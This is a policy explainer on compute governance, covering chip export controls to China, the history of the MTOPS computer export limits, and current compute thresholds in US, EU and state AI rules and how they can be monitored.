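Those who think the controls have failed usually point to systems. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* argues that Western commentators focus too much on single chips, and that China may be able to combine weaker ones into large working systems. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also said China is close behind, though he has a commercial interest in being allowed to sell there. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* accepts that the gap is closing on paper but says Chinese chips come with unreliable, poorly documented software.

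CloudMatrix is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Patel and colleagues described it partly to show how much it depended on Korean memory, Taiwanese silicon and foreign manufacturing equipment, and they wanted the US government to close those loopholes. In a LessWrong discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one participant complained that AI 2027's compute forecast ignored China. Another replied that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as American hardware and that US companies were investing four to five times as much. Multiplying these two differences gives an eight- to tenfold gap, close to the sevenfold gap in Epoch AI's national shares.

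Supporters of the export controls cite totals. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year but argued that the American lead in total computing power would matter more for the economy. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls for tighter controls, which would also hold back the company's competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes furthest, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, this is true only of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM); a hundredfold increase in all of Huawei's chip production would take it well past Nvidia's 2026 output.

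Most of these claims are compatible. Huawei can have a better linked system than Nvidia's 2025 rack and still make too few to supply China. China can be four years behind in chips, two years behind in sites and much less in models, because a developer can use more chips, train for longer, rent abroad or find better methods. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, but that analysts also credit greater efficiency for the narrowing gap. By November the outlook for China had worsened, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

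The level matters most when a government decides whether to allow a sale. An H200 is far slower than a B300, so selling it to China preserves Nvidia's lead in the best chip. But the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would equal more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

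## What happened when export controls counted single computers?

From 1991 to 2006, the United States rated high-performance computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a license to sell fast ones to countries such as China and Russia. By 2000 a buyer could get more than twice the permitted speed by linking computers that needed no license. The government then raised the limit almost sevenfold in 17 months, without establishing what foreign weapons programs could do with the faster machines.

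### How MTOPS scored a machine

At first the government controlled particular computer models. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan restricted a list of about ten of the fastest. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts that the industry soon changed too quickly for a list. In 1991 the two countries instead adopted a formula for computing performance and set the limit at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

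The score measured a machine's peak speed, roughly the number of floating-point operations it could do per second. It also counted other kinds of operations and adjusted for the length of the numbers, so officials could rate a personal computer and a supercomputer on one scale. Like today's H100-equivalents, it left out memory speed and connections. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, objected that the score depended mostly on a processor's clock rate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cites a 1997 meeting of experts who found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

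In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Companies needed no license to export computers to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. They needed one to export computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Africa. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The limit there was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, were practically forbidden.

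Sellers had to judge for themselves whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and that companies illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

The table combines figures from GAO, the Stanford study and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service history. The limits from 1996 on are those for tier 3.

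| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Other hardware at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | 4,000 to 5,000: computers too common to control in 1995 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | 70,000: best clusters of ordinary computers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 3,000 to 4,000: fastest mass-market processor |
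| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 6,500: one Intel Itanium processor |

### Why the limit rose faster than chips

The civilian limit rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002. A doubling of chip speed every two years would explain only an eightfold rise. Most new desktop computers sold in 2004 scored only 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, two to three times the score of the fastest ordinary processor of August 2000.

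The limit rose faster than chip speeds because the government based it on whole computers that it expected to become common, and chose computers with more processors each time. In August 2000 it set the limit just above 26,000 MTOPS, the rating of an eight-processor computer it expected. In January 2002 it set the limit at about the rating of a server with 32 Itanium processors. Between those two machines, the speed per processor rose 1.8-fold and the number of processors rose fourfold. About 70% of the increase, measured in doublings, therefore came from choosing a larger machine.

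America's allies followed later. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, kept its limit at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2002, when its members agreed to raise it to 190,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the matching change to the general American control level a year later.

### Clusters above the limit

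In December 2000 GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective, because a country could link many computers that were each below the limit. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. That was ten times the civilian limit in force when the committee reported, and 2.5 times the August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Eight of the fastest personal computers of 2000 were enough to reach the August limit if their ratings were simply added together.

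Between February and November 2000, GAO's investigators reviewed government and industry studies and interviewed officials from four departments, the CIA, three weapons laboratories and four computer manufacturers. They also spoke to the scientist responsible for the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful computers. They did not build or test a cluster themselves. GAO pointed out that adding up the MTOPS of a cluster's processors, as its comparison did, overstates the cluster's performance because it ignores the time needed to distribute tasks and exchange results.

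There was good evidence that clusters were useful. Livermore's analysts estimated that linking computers added only 10% to 30% to their price, and that the best clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the leading parallel supercomputers. Software for clusters was widely available, and universities around the world taught students to program them. GAO's report shows a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. In 1999, a congressional committee found that Chinese buyers were linking less powerful American computers, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

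Running a cluster was harder than building one. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between disks and networks by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this extra work would matter less in China and India, where skilled labor was cheap.

GAO collected twelve possible remedies but did not judge whether they would work. One was to count processors instead of MTOPS, but experts could not agree on what a processor was, much as Nvidia later changed its definition of a GPU. Another was to rate each computer as if all its processor slots were full. This would have caught a buyer who ordered a four-slot machine with one processor and added three later, but not a buyer who linked several machines.

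Two of the ideas dealt with clusters directly. The government could raise the limit to the level that clusters had reached, which meant giving up control of everything slower, or it could restrict the switches and interface cards that link computers. Officials and manufacturers considered the second idea nearly impossible because the equipment was cheap and factories in many countries could make it.

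GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to assess all the options and that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the United States needed. Both departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents to show it. According to GAO's later record, Commerce's advisers convened a panel in 2004. The Defense Department took no action on countermeasures.

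### Protecting software instead

The Defense Department went further in a study of February 2, 2001, quoted in Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software*. It found that by late 1999 buyers could easily get around the MTOPS controls, and it recommended abandoning them and protecting the specialized software that the United States uses for national security. President Clinton had proposed much the same policy three weeks earlier, keeping controls on computer hardware for only seven countries.

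The argument for controlling software is strongest for nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulating a nuclear explosion takes programs and data that come partly from real tests. Few countries have conducted such tests, and they keep the results secret. A faster computer cannot replace this information. But much of the most valuable software was already classified, and anyone could download a free operating system for a cluster.

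In *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Westin (2001) told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that the new policy lacked support. The technical report behind the policy claimed that tier 3 countries had the skills to build clusters of any speed, but Defense officials could not produce evidence for this. The report also rejected some alternative measures as too expensive without estimating their cost. Nobody had yet developed the software controls that were supposed to replace the limits on hardware.

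### Did the evidence justify higher limits?

GAO criticized each increase in the limits, even though its finding about clusters might seem to support raising them. A 1997 law required the president to tell Congress how widely foreign companies sold computers of the newly permitted speeds, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect American security.

The increase to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 took account of clusters, but Westin noted that the Defense Department did not expect clusters to reach that speed until the end of the year. Customers in tier 3 countries could therefore buy a finished machine almost a year before they could build a cluster as fast.

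The same decision weakened an early warning system. Companies previously had to notify the Commerce Department of some sales that were too small to need a license. Between February 1998 and September 2000, the department received 3,764 complete notices and asked for a license application in 204 cases. It denied or returned 165 of those applications, some over concerns about the buyer and others for missing information. The new rules removed this check by setting the notification limit at the same level as the license limit.

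The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on an incorrect forecast. The president's report predicted that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten manufacturers. When investigators contacted them for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making one. A market research firm found that nobody had shipped any in the first quarter of 2002. Commerce officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not done the formal study of foreign supply that their own regulations provided for.

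The Commerce Department answered by quoting GAO's December 2000 report and arguing that if clusters made the controls ineffective, there was little point in keeping the limit low. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and harder to run, and that a higher limit spared foreign buyers these drawbacks. Both positions are reasonable. Limits on single machines could no longer keep a determined government from getting a fast computer, but they could still delay it and make it spend more. Nobody had measured how long the delay was or how much it was worth.

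GAO and the State Department also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that computers rated at 190,000 MTOPS or less met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. GAO took this to mean that the new limit would release almost everything of military value. The State Department saw it as a sign that the controls had been protecting little, since other countries could do most of that work on uncontrolled machines, though somewhat more slowly.

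### Which jobs needed one fast machine?

Goodman and colleagues had argued in 1995 that an export limit makes sense only if some important military problem requires a fast computer, a hostile country can work on that problem, and the government can keep such computers from that country. The first condition sets an upper bound for the limit, and the last sets a lower bound.

For the lower bound, they considered a computer's unit sales, size, price, number of dealers and ease of upgrading. They concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that the figure would pass 16,000 by the end of the decade. In 1998, GAO criticized this part of the study for lacking evidence. For example, the number of units at which tracking supposedly became difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand.

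For the upper bound, the researchers found one group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another group, for military operations, starting at about 10,000. The military group included detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. A ship under attack needs an answer within seconds, so running a slower computer for longer wouldn't help. Weapons designers can usually wait longer for results. A 1998 Energy Department study found that personal computers were adequate for designing simple nuclear weapons, though faster machines could help China improve its more advanced designs.

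Time pressure was one reason to prefer a single machine to a cluster. The other was that some problems do not divide into parts that separate processors can work on at once, a limit described by Amdahl's law. According to GAO, industry experts estimated the market for the specialized computers these problems required at about 300 a year. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of these single systems, and that the spread of clusters did not justify lifting export controls on every kind of fast computer.

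Some of the department's own offices disagreed. Its science and technology office thought foreign countries could already build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS, but the Defense Intelligence Agency believed they still faced serious obstacles.

The second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found that the case for controls was weakening. It concluded that limits on hardware could still work, but that few uses clearly met all three conditions. It listed 194 military uses of fast computers. American users ran 172 of these on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS and 190 on machines of up to 85,000, so the January 2001 increase from 28,000 to 85,000 covered 18 more uses.

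These numbers are a poor guide to what a foreign program would have needed. They record the computers Americans used for each job, and the researchers warned that a slower one might also have worked. The researchers had asked the US government which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, but received few answers.

### The measure of 2006

The panel of 2004 agreed on a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance, and the Wassenaar countries adopted it in December 2005. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules that April. The formula takes a computer's peak speed in arithmetic with numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies it by a weight:

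adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which an ordinary computer reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector computer at only 0.83 trillion. The government was therefore strictest about vector computers, which were built to special order and were the hardest to replace with clusters.

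This was an improvement, but the formula still rated one computer at a time and left out memory and connections. As before, a buyer could link several machines that were each below the limit. The State Department had warned in 2002 that a similar measure would have the same problems as MTOPS, and it was right about clusters.

GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the new limit would also end the license requirement for all but one of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002. The departments had not recorded why they chose 0.75, and GAO did not assess whether the formula was the best alternative to MTOPS. Even with a better formula, the government had to keep raising the limit as computers improved. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*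 describes a later rule that raised it again after a report to Congress in February 2011.

### What carries over to AI chips

A limit on the speed of one AI chip has the same weakness, because buyers can make up for slower chips with more of them, as Huawei did with CloudMatrix.

But the scale is now much larger. In 2000 a laboratory could exceed the limit with eight personal computers, which it could buy in any large city. A competitor to the leading AI developers now needs roughly 100,000 chips. The $3 billion of chips that smugglers may have moved through Malaysia in two years would fill only about one such cluster.

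Under the 1995 Stanford test, several thousand units were considered too many to track. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year, so they would fail that part of the test. But AI chips come from far fewer sources than the processors of 2000 did. A handful of companies design them, nearly all the advanced ones pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. A government can restrict supply at these points even if it cannot track every chip.

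The connections between chips also matter more. The experts in 2000 saw no way to control ordinary network equipment, but large AI models need much faster links, which the manufacturer builds into the machine. Export rules can therefore cover these links along with the chips, although Huawei already makes its own. AI training is also easier to divide among processors than many of the military problems that clusters handled badly, so a country with enough chips and fast links would face fewer of the difficulties that GAO described.

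## Which unit do today's compute rules count?

American and European rules now measure computing power at almost every level, from one chip to a whole country, so a company can be far above one limit and far below another. Of the nine limits in the table, five were in force in December 2026 and New York's was about to take effect. The US government had withdrawn the other three.

Several of the American limits use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

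| Rule | What it counts | Limit | Status in December 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule of January 2026 | One chip | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second | In force | How many chips a buyer links |
| US definition of a supercomputer | One system in a limited space | 10^17 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, or 2 × 10^17 with 32-bit | In force | Speed with the shorter numbers used in AI |
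| Executive Order 14110, clusters | One data center | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 | Jobs that span several sites |
| Executive Order 14110, models | One model | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Computing after release |
| EU AI Act | One model | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Computing after release |
| California's SB 53 | One model, plus its developer's revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million for the strictest duties | In force | Rich developers with little revenue |
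| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California |
| AI Diffusion Rule | One country | TPP of 790 million | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 | How a country's users share the chips |
| US remote-access rule | What one data center, or several linked ones, supplies to Chinese companies | TPP of 12 million | In force since November 19 | Small rentals at many unlinked sites |

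### One chip

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because it is half as fast with numbers twice as long. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest score counts. Nvidia's B300 gains so much speed with 4-bit numbers that its TPP is about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the H100's score, although the B300 is only 2.5 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses this score to decide how to review applications to sell chips to China. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, previously presumed that it would refuse a license. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip is below both limits in the table. The bureau's examples of chips that qualify are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well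 below both limits, with the same score as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit. The B200 scores 36,000 and doesn't qualify.

The memory limit corrects one weakness of the old MTOPS score. But the rule sets no limit on the connections between chips, which exporters only have to report. The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, covered these connections. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did arithmetic as fast as the originals. A year later, the bureau replaced the connection criterion with others based on arithmetic speed.

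The January rule also caps the volume of each product exported to China at half the volume US customers have received since the product went on sale, so the cap rises with US sales. The bureau's summary states the cap in units shipped and the legal text states it in TPP, but these are equivalent for a single product.

Nvidia reported shipping 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s for American customers, the cap on H200 sales to China would have been 2 million. American sales would therefore have to be much larger before China could buy the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' example. But a cap of 1 million would still let China buy more computing power than Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

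A Chinese company can apply for case-by-case review of H200s for a data center in China, but the bureau still presumes it will refuse the same chips if the company's data center is in another country.

### One system or one data center

American companies also need a license to supply certain goods for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer by its speed within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 racks. An H100 does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so 1,500 of them in that space qualify as a supercomputer.

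This definition fits AI poorly, as Nvidia's newer chips show. Few AI programs use 64-bit numbers, so Nvidia cut the B300's 64-bit speed to about 1.3 trillion operations per second. It would take some 77,000 B300s to reach the 64-bit limit, but only about 2,700, in 37 racks, to qualify under the 32-bit limit. A cluster of chips designed only for 16-bit and shorter numbers would not qualify at any size.

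President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closer to measuring AI clusters. It required companies to report any group of machines in a single data center that were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order counted operations on whole numbers as well as FLOP, but didn't specify how many bits the numbers should have. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size of the largest at the end of 2024, was just under the threshold when measured with 16-bit numbers and at about twice the threshold with 8-bit numbers.

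The order counted computing power only within a single data center, which left another gap because Google was soon splitting training runs across several. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### One country

A week earlier, the Biden administration had issued a rule that would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, so the United States could control where developers trained them by controlling where the clusters were. The rule required a license for advanced chips worldwide, with broad exceptions for close allies. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained largely cut off, and most others received a quota.

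Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as a total processing performance of 790 million per country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the bureau would presume approval of license applications under the quota and refusal of those above it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same quota as 50,000 advanced GPUs and says a government could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States.

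The two descriptions were equivalent only for chips like the H100. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by TrendForce, calculated that each country would get 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027 and warned that the caps might shrink in practice as hardware improved. A country that bought B300s would have reached the limit with about 14,600 chips.

The quota also allowed more than its purpose suggested, because a country could use it to train a model whose weights (its trained parameters) fell under the rule's own export controls. With all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, a country could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. Hogan Lovells reports that the controls on model weights began at 10^26 operations.

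Small orders were another loophole. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a license, and these did not count toward a country's quota. Thirty such buyers could have doubled that country's supply.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so the rule was never tested.

### What is "significant" computing power?

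Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that export controls do not apply to a company that provides computing capacity over a network. In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for a Chinese-headquartered company need a license wherever the company operates, but that guidance concerned the chips themselves, not remote access to them.

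The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of the gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country on the US arms embargo list. The rule also formally rescinded the country quotas.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, in one data center or across several linked ones. This equals 758 H100s, or about 220 B300s, which fill three racks. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

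The limit is low for training a leading model. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a customer just under the limit would need more than two years to train a model like GPT-4.

The rule is less of an obstacle to running models than to training them. Suppose a Chinese company rented 750 H100s from each of a hundred unconnected data centers. It would have 75,000 H100s, with almost as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus. It could not use them together for a conventional training run without linking the sites, which would bring them under the rule. But each site could hold 37 copies of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model from earlier examples and answer requests by itself.

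Whether the limit is crossed also depends on how officials count the Chinese companies at a data center. Ten start-ups with 80 H100s each would cross it if officials combined them, but not if officials counted each company separately. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to send the bureau comments on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up computing power.

Whether computing power counts toward the limit also depends on its use. Computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online stores and social networks, is exempt. If two customers rent identical clusters, one for such a system and the other for a language model, only the second cluster counts.

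### Adding up one model's training

The EU AI Act and the state laws count the operations used to train a model, not the hardware. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

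The EU total covers everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and generating synthetic data (training material written by AI). Generating synthetic data can exceed the threshold by itself. Writing five trillion tokens of training text with a 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Testing a finished model doesn't count under this definition, because it doesn't make the model more capable.

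In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission lets developers estimate training compute with either of the methods that OpenAI used in 2018, one based on the chips and their running time and the other on the model's design. Developers should make the estimate before a large pretraining run begins, and it should be accurate to within 30%.

California's SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a developer that builds a reasoning model on an older base model has to include the computing used to train the base. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach.

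Neither method includes most of the experiments a developer runs while building a model, which took two thirds of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. Both also leave out the computing a model uses to answer requests after its release.

The laws differ on what happens when another company modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. It could therefore use up to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties, although a new model trained with that much compute would be well over the EU threshold.

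### A company with two sites and older chips

A hypothetical developer has 150,000 Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, at each of two linked sites in different countries. Each chip does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 5,000. At 40% utilization, the two sites can complete a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 25 days.

| Rule | The developer's figure | Result |
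|---|---|---|
| January 2026 chip rule | TPP of 5,000 per chip | Sales to China can get case-by-case review |
| Supercomputer definition | 5,100 chips are enough | A small part of each site qualifies if it is packed closely |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 4.7 × 10^19 per site with 16-bit numbers, 9.4 × 10^19 with 8-bit | No report required |
| AI Diffusion Rule | TPP of about 750 million per site | Each site fits within one country's quota |
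| Remote-access rule | TPP of 1.5 billion across both sites | Applies if Chinese companies use more than about 2,400 chips |
| EU AI Act | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Eight times the threshold |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Below the threshold |
| California and New York | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Below the threshold |

The developer has as much computing power as 95,000 H100s. Those H100s would have exceeded the order's cluster limit if they were all in one data center and officials counted 8-bit operations. They would have used almost twice the quota if they were all in one country. Splitting them among sites in different countries avoids both limits, even though the sites train the same model.

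If the developer now uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning on the model, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would come under California's law. If it instead used that compute to generate synthetic data with another model, the EU total would rise by the same amount, but the Californian total would probably stay at 8 × 10^25. Even after crossing the Californian threshold, the developer would avoid the strictest duties if it and its affiliates had no more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

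### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for such thresholds because they consider training compute the best single measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but nobody has them until the model exists.

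The threshold also spares small developers because reaching it is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They would use it only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The results of those tests, not the FLOP total, would determine what safeguards a model needs.

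Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base rules on. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, did better than Falcon-180B on common benchmarks with about a twentieth of the parameters and a fifth of the training compute.

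Those two models came out seven months apart, so the comparison mostly shows how fast methods improve. Among models of the same generation, such as Meta's Llama 3 series, more training compute still goes with better results. The filter can therefore work on any one date, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, an ability that required 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would require only 2 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later.

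Heim had addressed this problem with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argued that better methods also help the largest developers, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability first. Regulators can then prepare before smaller developers catch up. This is a good reason to watch the largest runs, but watching them offers no protection once the ability takes little compute to develop.

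Hooker also objected that training FLOP leaves out techniques that improve a finished model, such as letting it reason for longer or use tools. This objection has become stronger since 2024, as reasoning models have made large gains with little extra pretraining. She also noted that a given FLOP count means different things for different kinds of models. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

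Her complaint that no released model met the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations was correct at the time. Supporters could answer that the threshold was meant for future models. A month after Trump revoked the order, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was probably above the threshold.

The Joint Research Centre, which gives the European Commission scientific advice, has raised similar concerns about the EU threshold, including the effects of better algorithms and of improvements made after pretraining. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is another difficulty because the small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. For this reason, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some distilled models, provided the computing used to make them cost more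 than $5 million.

The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. California has no comparable way to add a single model. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

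Hooker proposed combining other measures of risk with a threshold that moves with the field, such as one covering a fixed percentage of the most computing-intensive models each year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a developer would have trouble knowing before a training run whether its model would qualify, because that depends on what its competitors train. This uncertainty would remove one of the main advantages of Heim and Koessler's filter.

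### Regulating large developers instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using the company as the unit. The rules would apply to companies that spend a great deal on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year, instead of to models above a certain size.

They argue that many risks depend on how a company operates. It may use a powerful model internally for months before release, or fail to protect its research from theft. A law that applies to one model at a time can miss both. A limit on each model also gives a developer a reason to stay just below it, or to improve the model in ways that don't count toward it.

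A threshold based on research spending would have covered OpenAI in 2024 even if it had not trained GPT-4.5, because that model's final training run used less than a tenth of the company's R&D computing budget.

A rule for large developers, defined by spending, can miss a small company that makes a dangerous model, especially by distilling or modifying a published one. Spending is also hard to define. A large company may spend billions on recommendation systems that have little to do with the risks in question, and its accountants have some freedom in what they call research. These are reasons to supplement the rule, but model thresholds are no better at catching small developers, since a cheap model usually has a low FLOP total too.

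California's law combines the two units. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when it releases the model. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending but can lag years behind it, so a start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would not need a plan, even if it trained the largest model in the world.

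### How many models will cross the thresholds?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. The first, GPT-4, had come out two years earlier. Epoch AI separately projected that year that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a similar forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

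| Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The first two rows give 90% ranges, and the last gives median forecasts. The number of new models that exceed the fixed thresholds rises each year. If the largest run grows 4.2-fold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be only a tenth of the largest run's size in 19 months, too low to single out the leader.

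The forecasts also depend on what counts as one model. OpenAI has released several products from the same base model, and each can exceed a threshold because its total includes the compute used to train the base. A regulator that counts every version as a new model will have many more to examine than one that groups them by base, even if developers do no more large training runs.

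## What can be monitored at each level?

A compute limit works only if someone can check whether a company has crossed it. Sales records, satellite images, cloud bills and developers' own reports all help, but each covers only some of the steps between the chip and the finished model.

| Level | What outsiders can see | Who holds the best records | Precision | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
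| Chip | Revenue from sales; rough location of chips that report it | Chipmakers and resellers | About 20 miles at best for location | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Site | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply | Operators and utilities | Usually within a factor of 1.3 for record holders; about 2 for Huawei's Horinger | Type of chip, customer, job |
| Customer | Reported spending and power capacity | Cloud companies | Exact chip-hours for the cloud company, rough totals for others | How the customer divides its chips among jobs |
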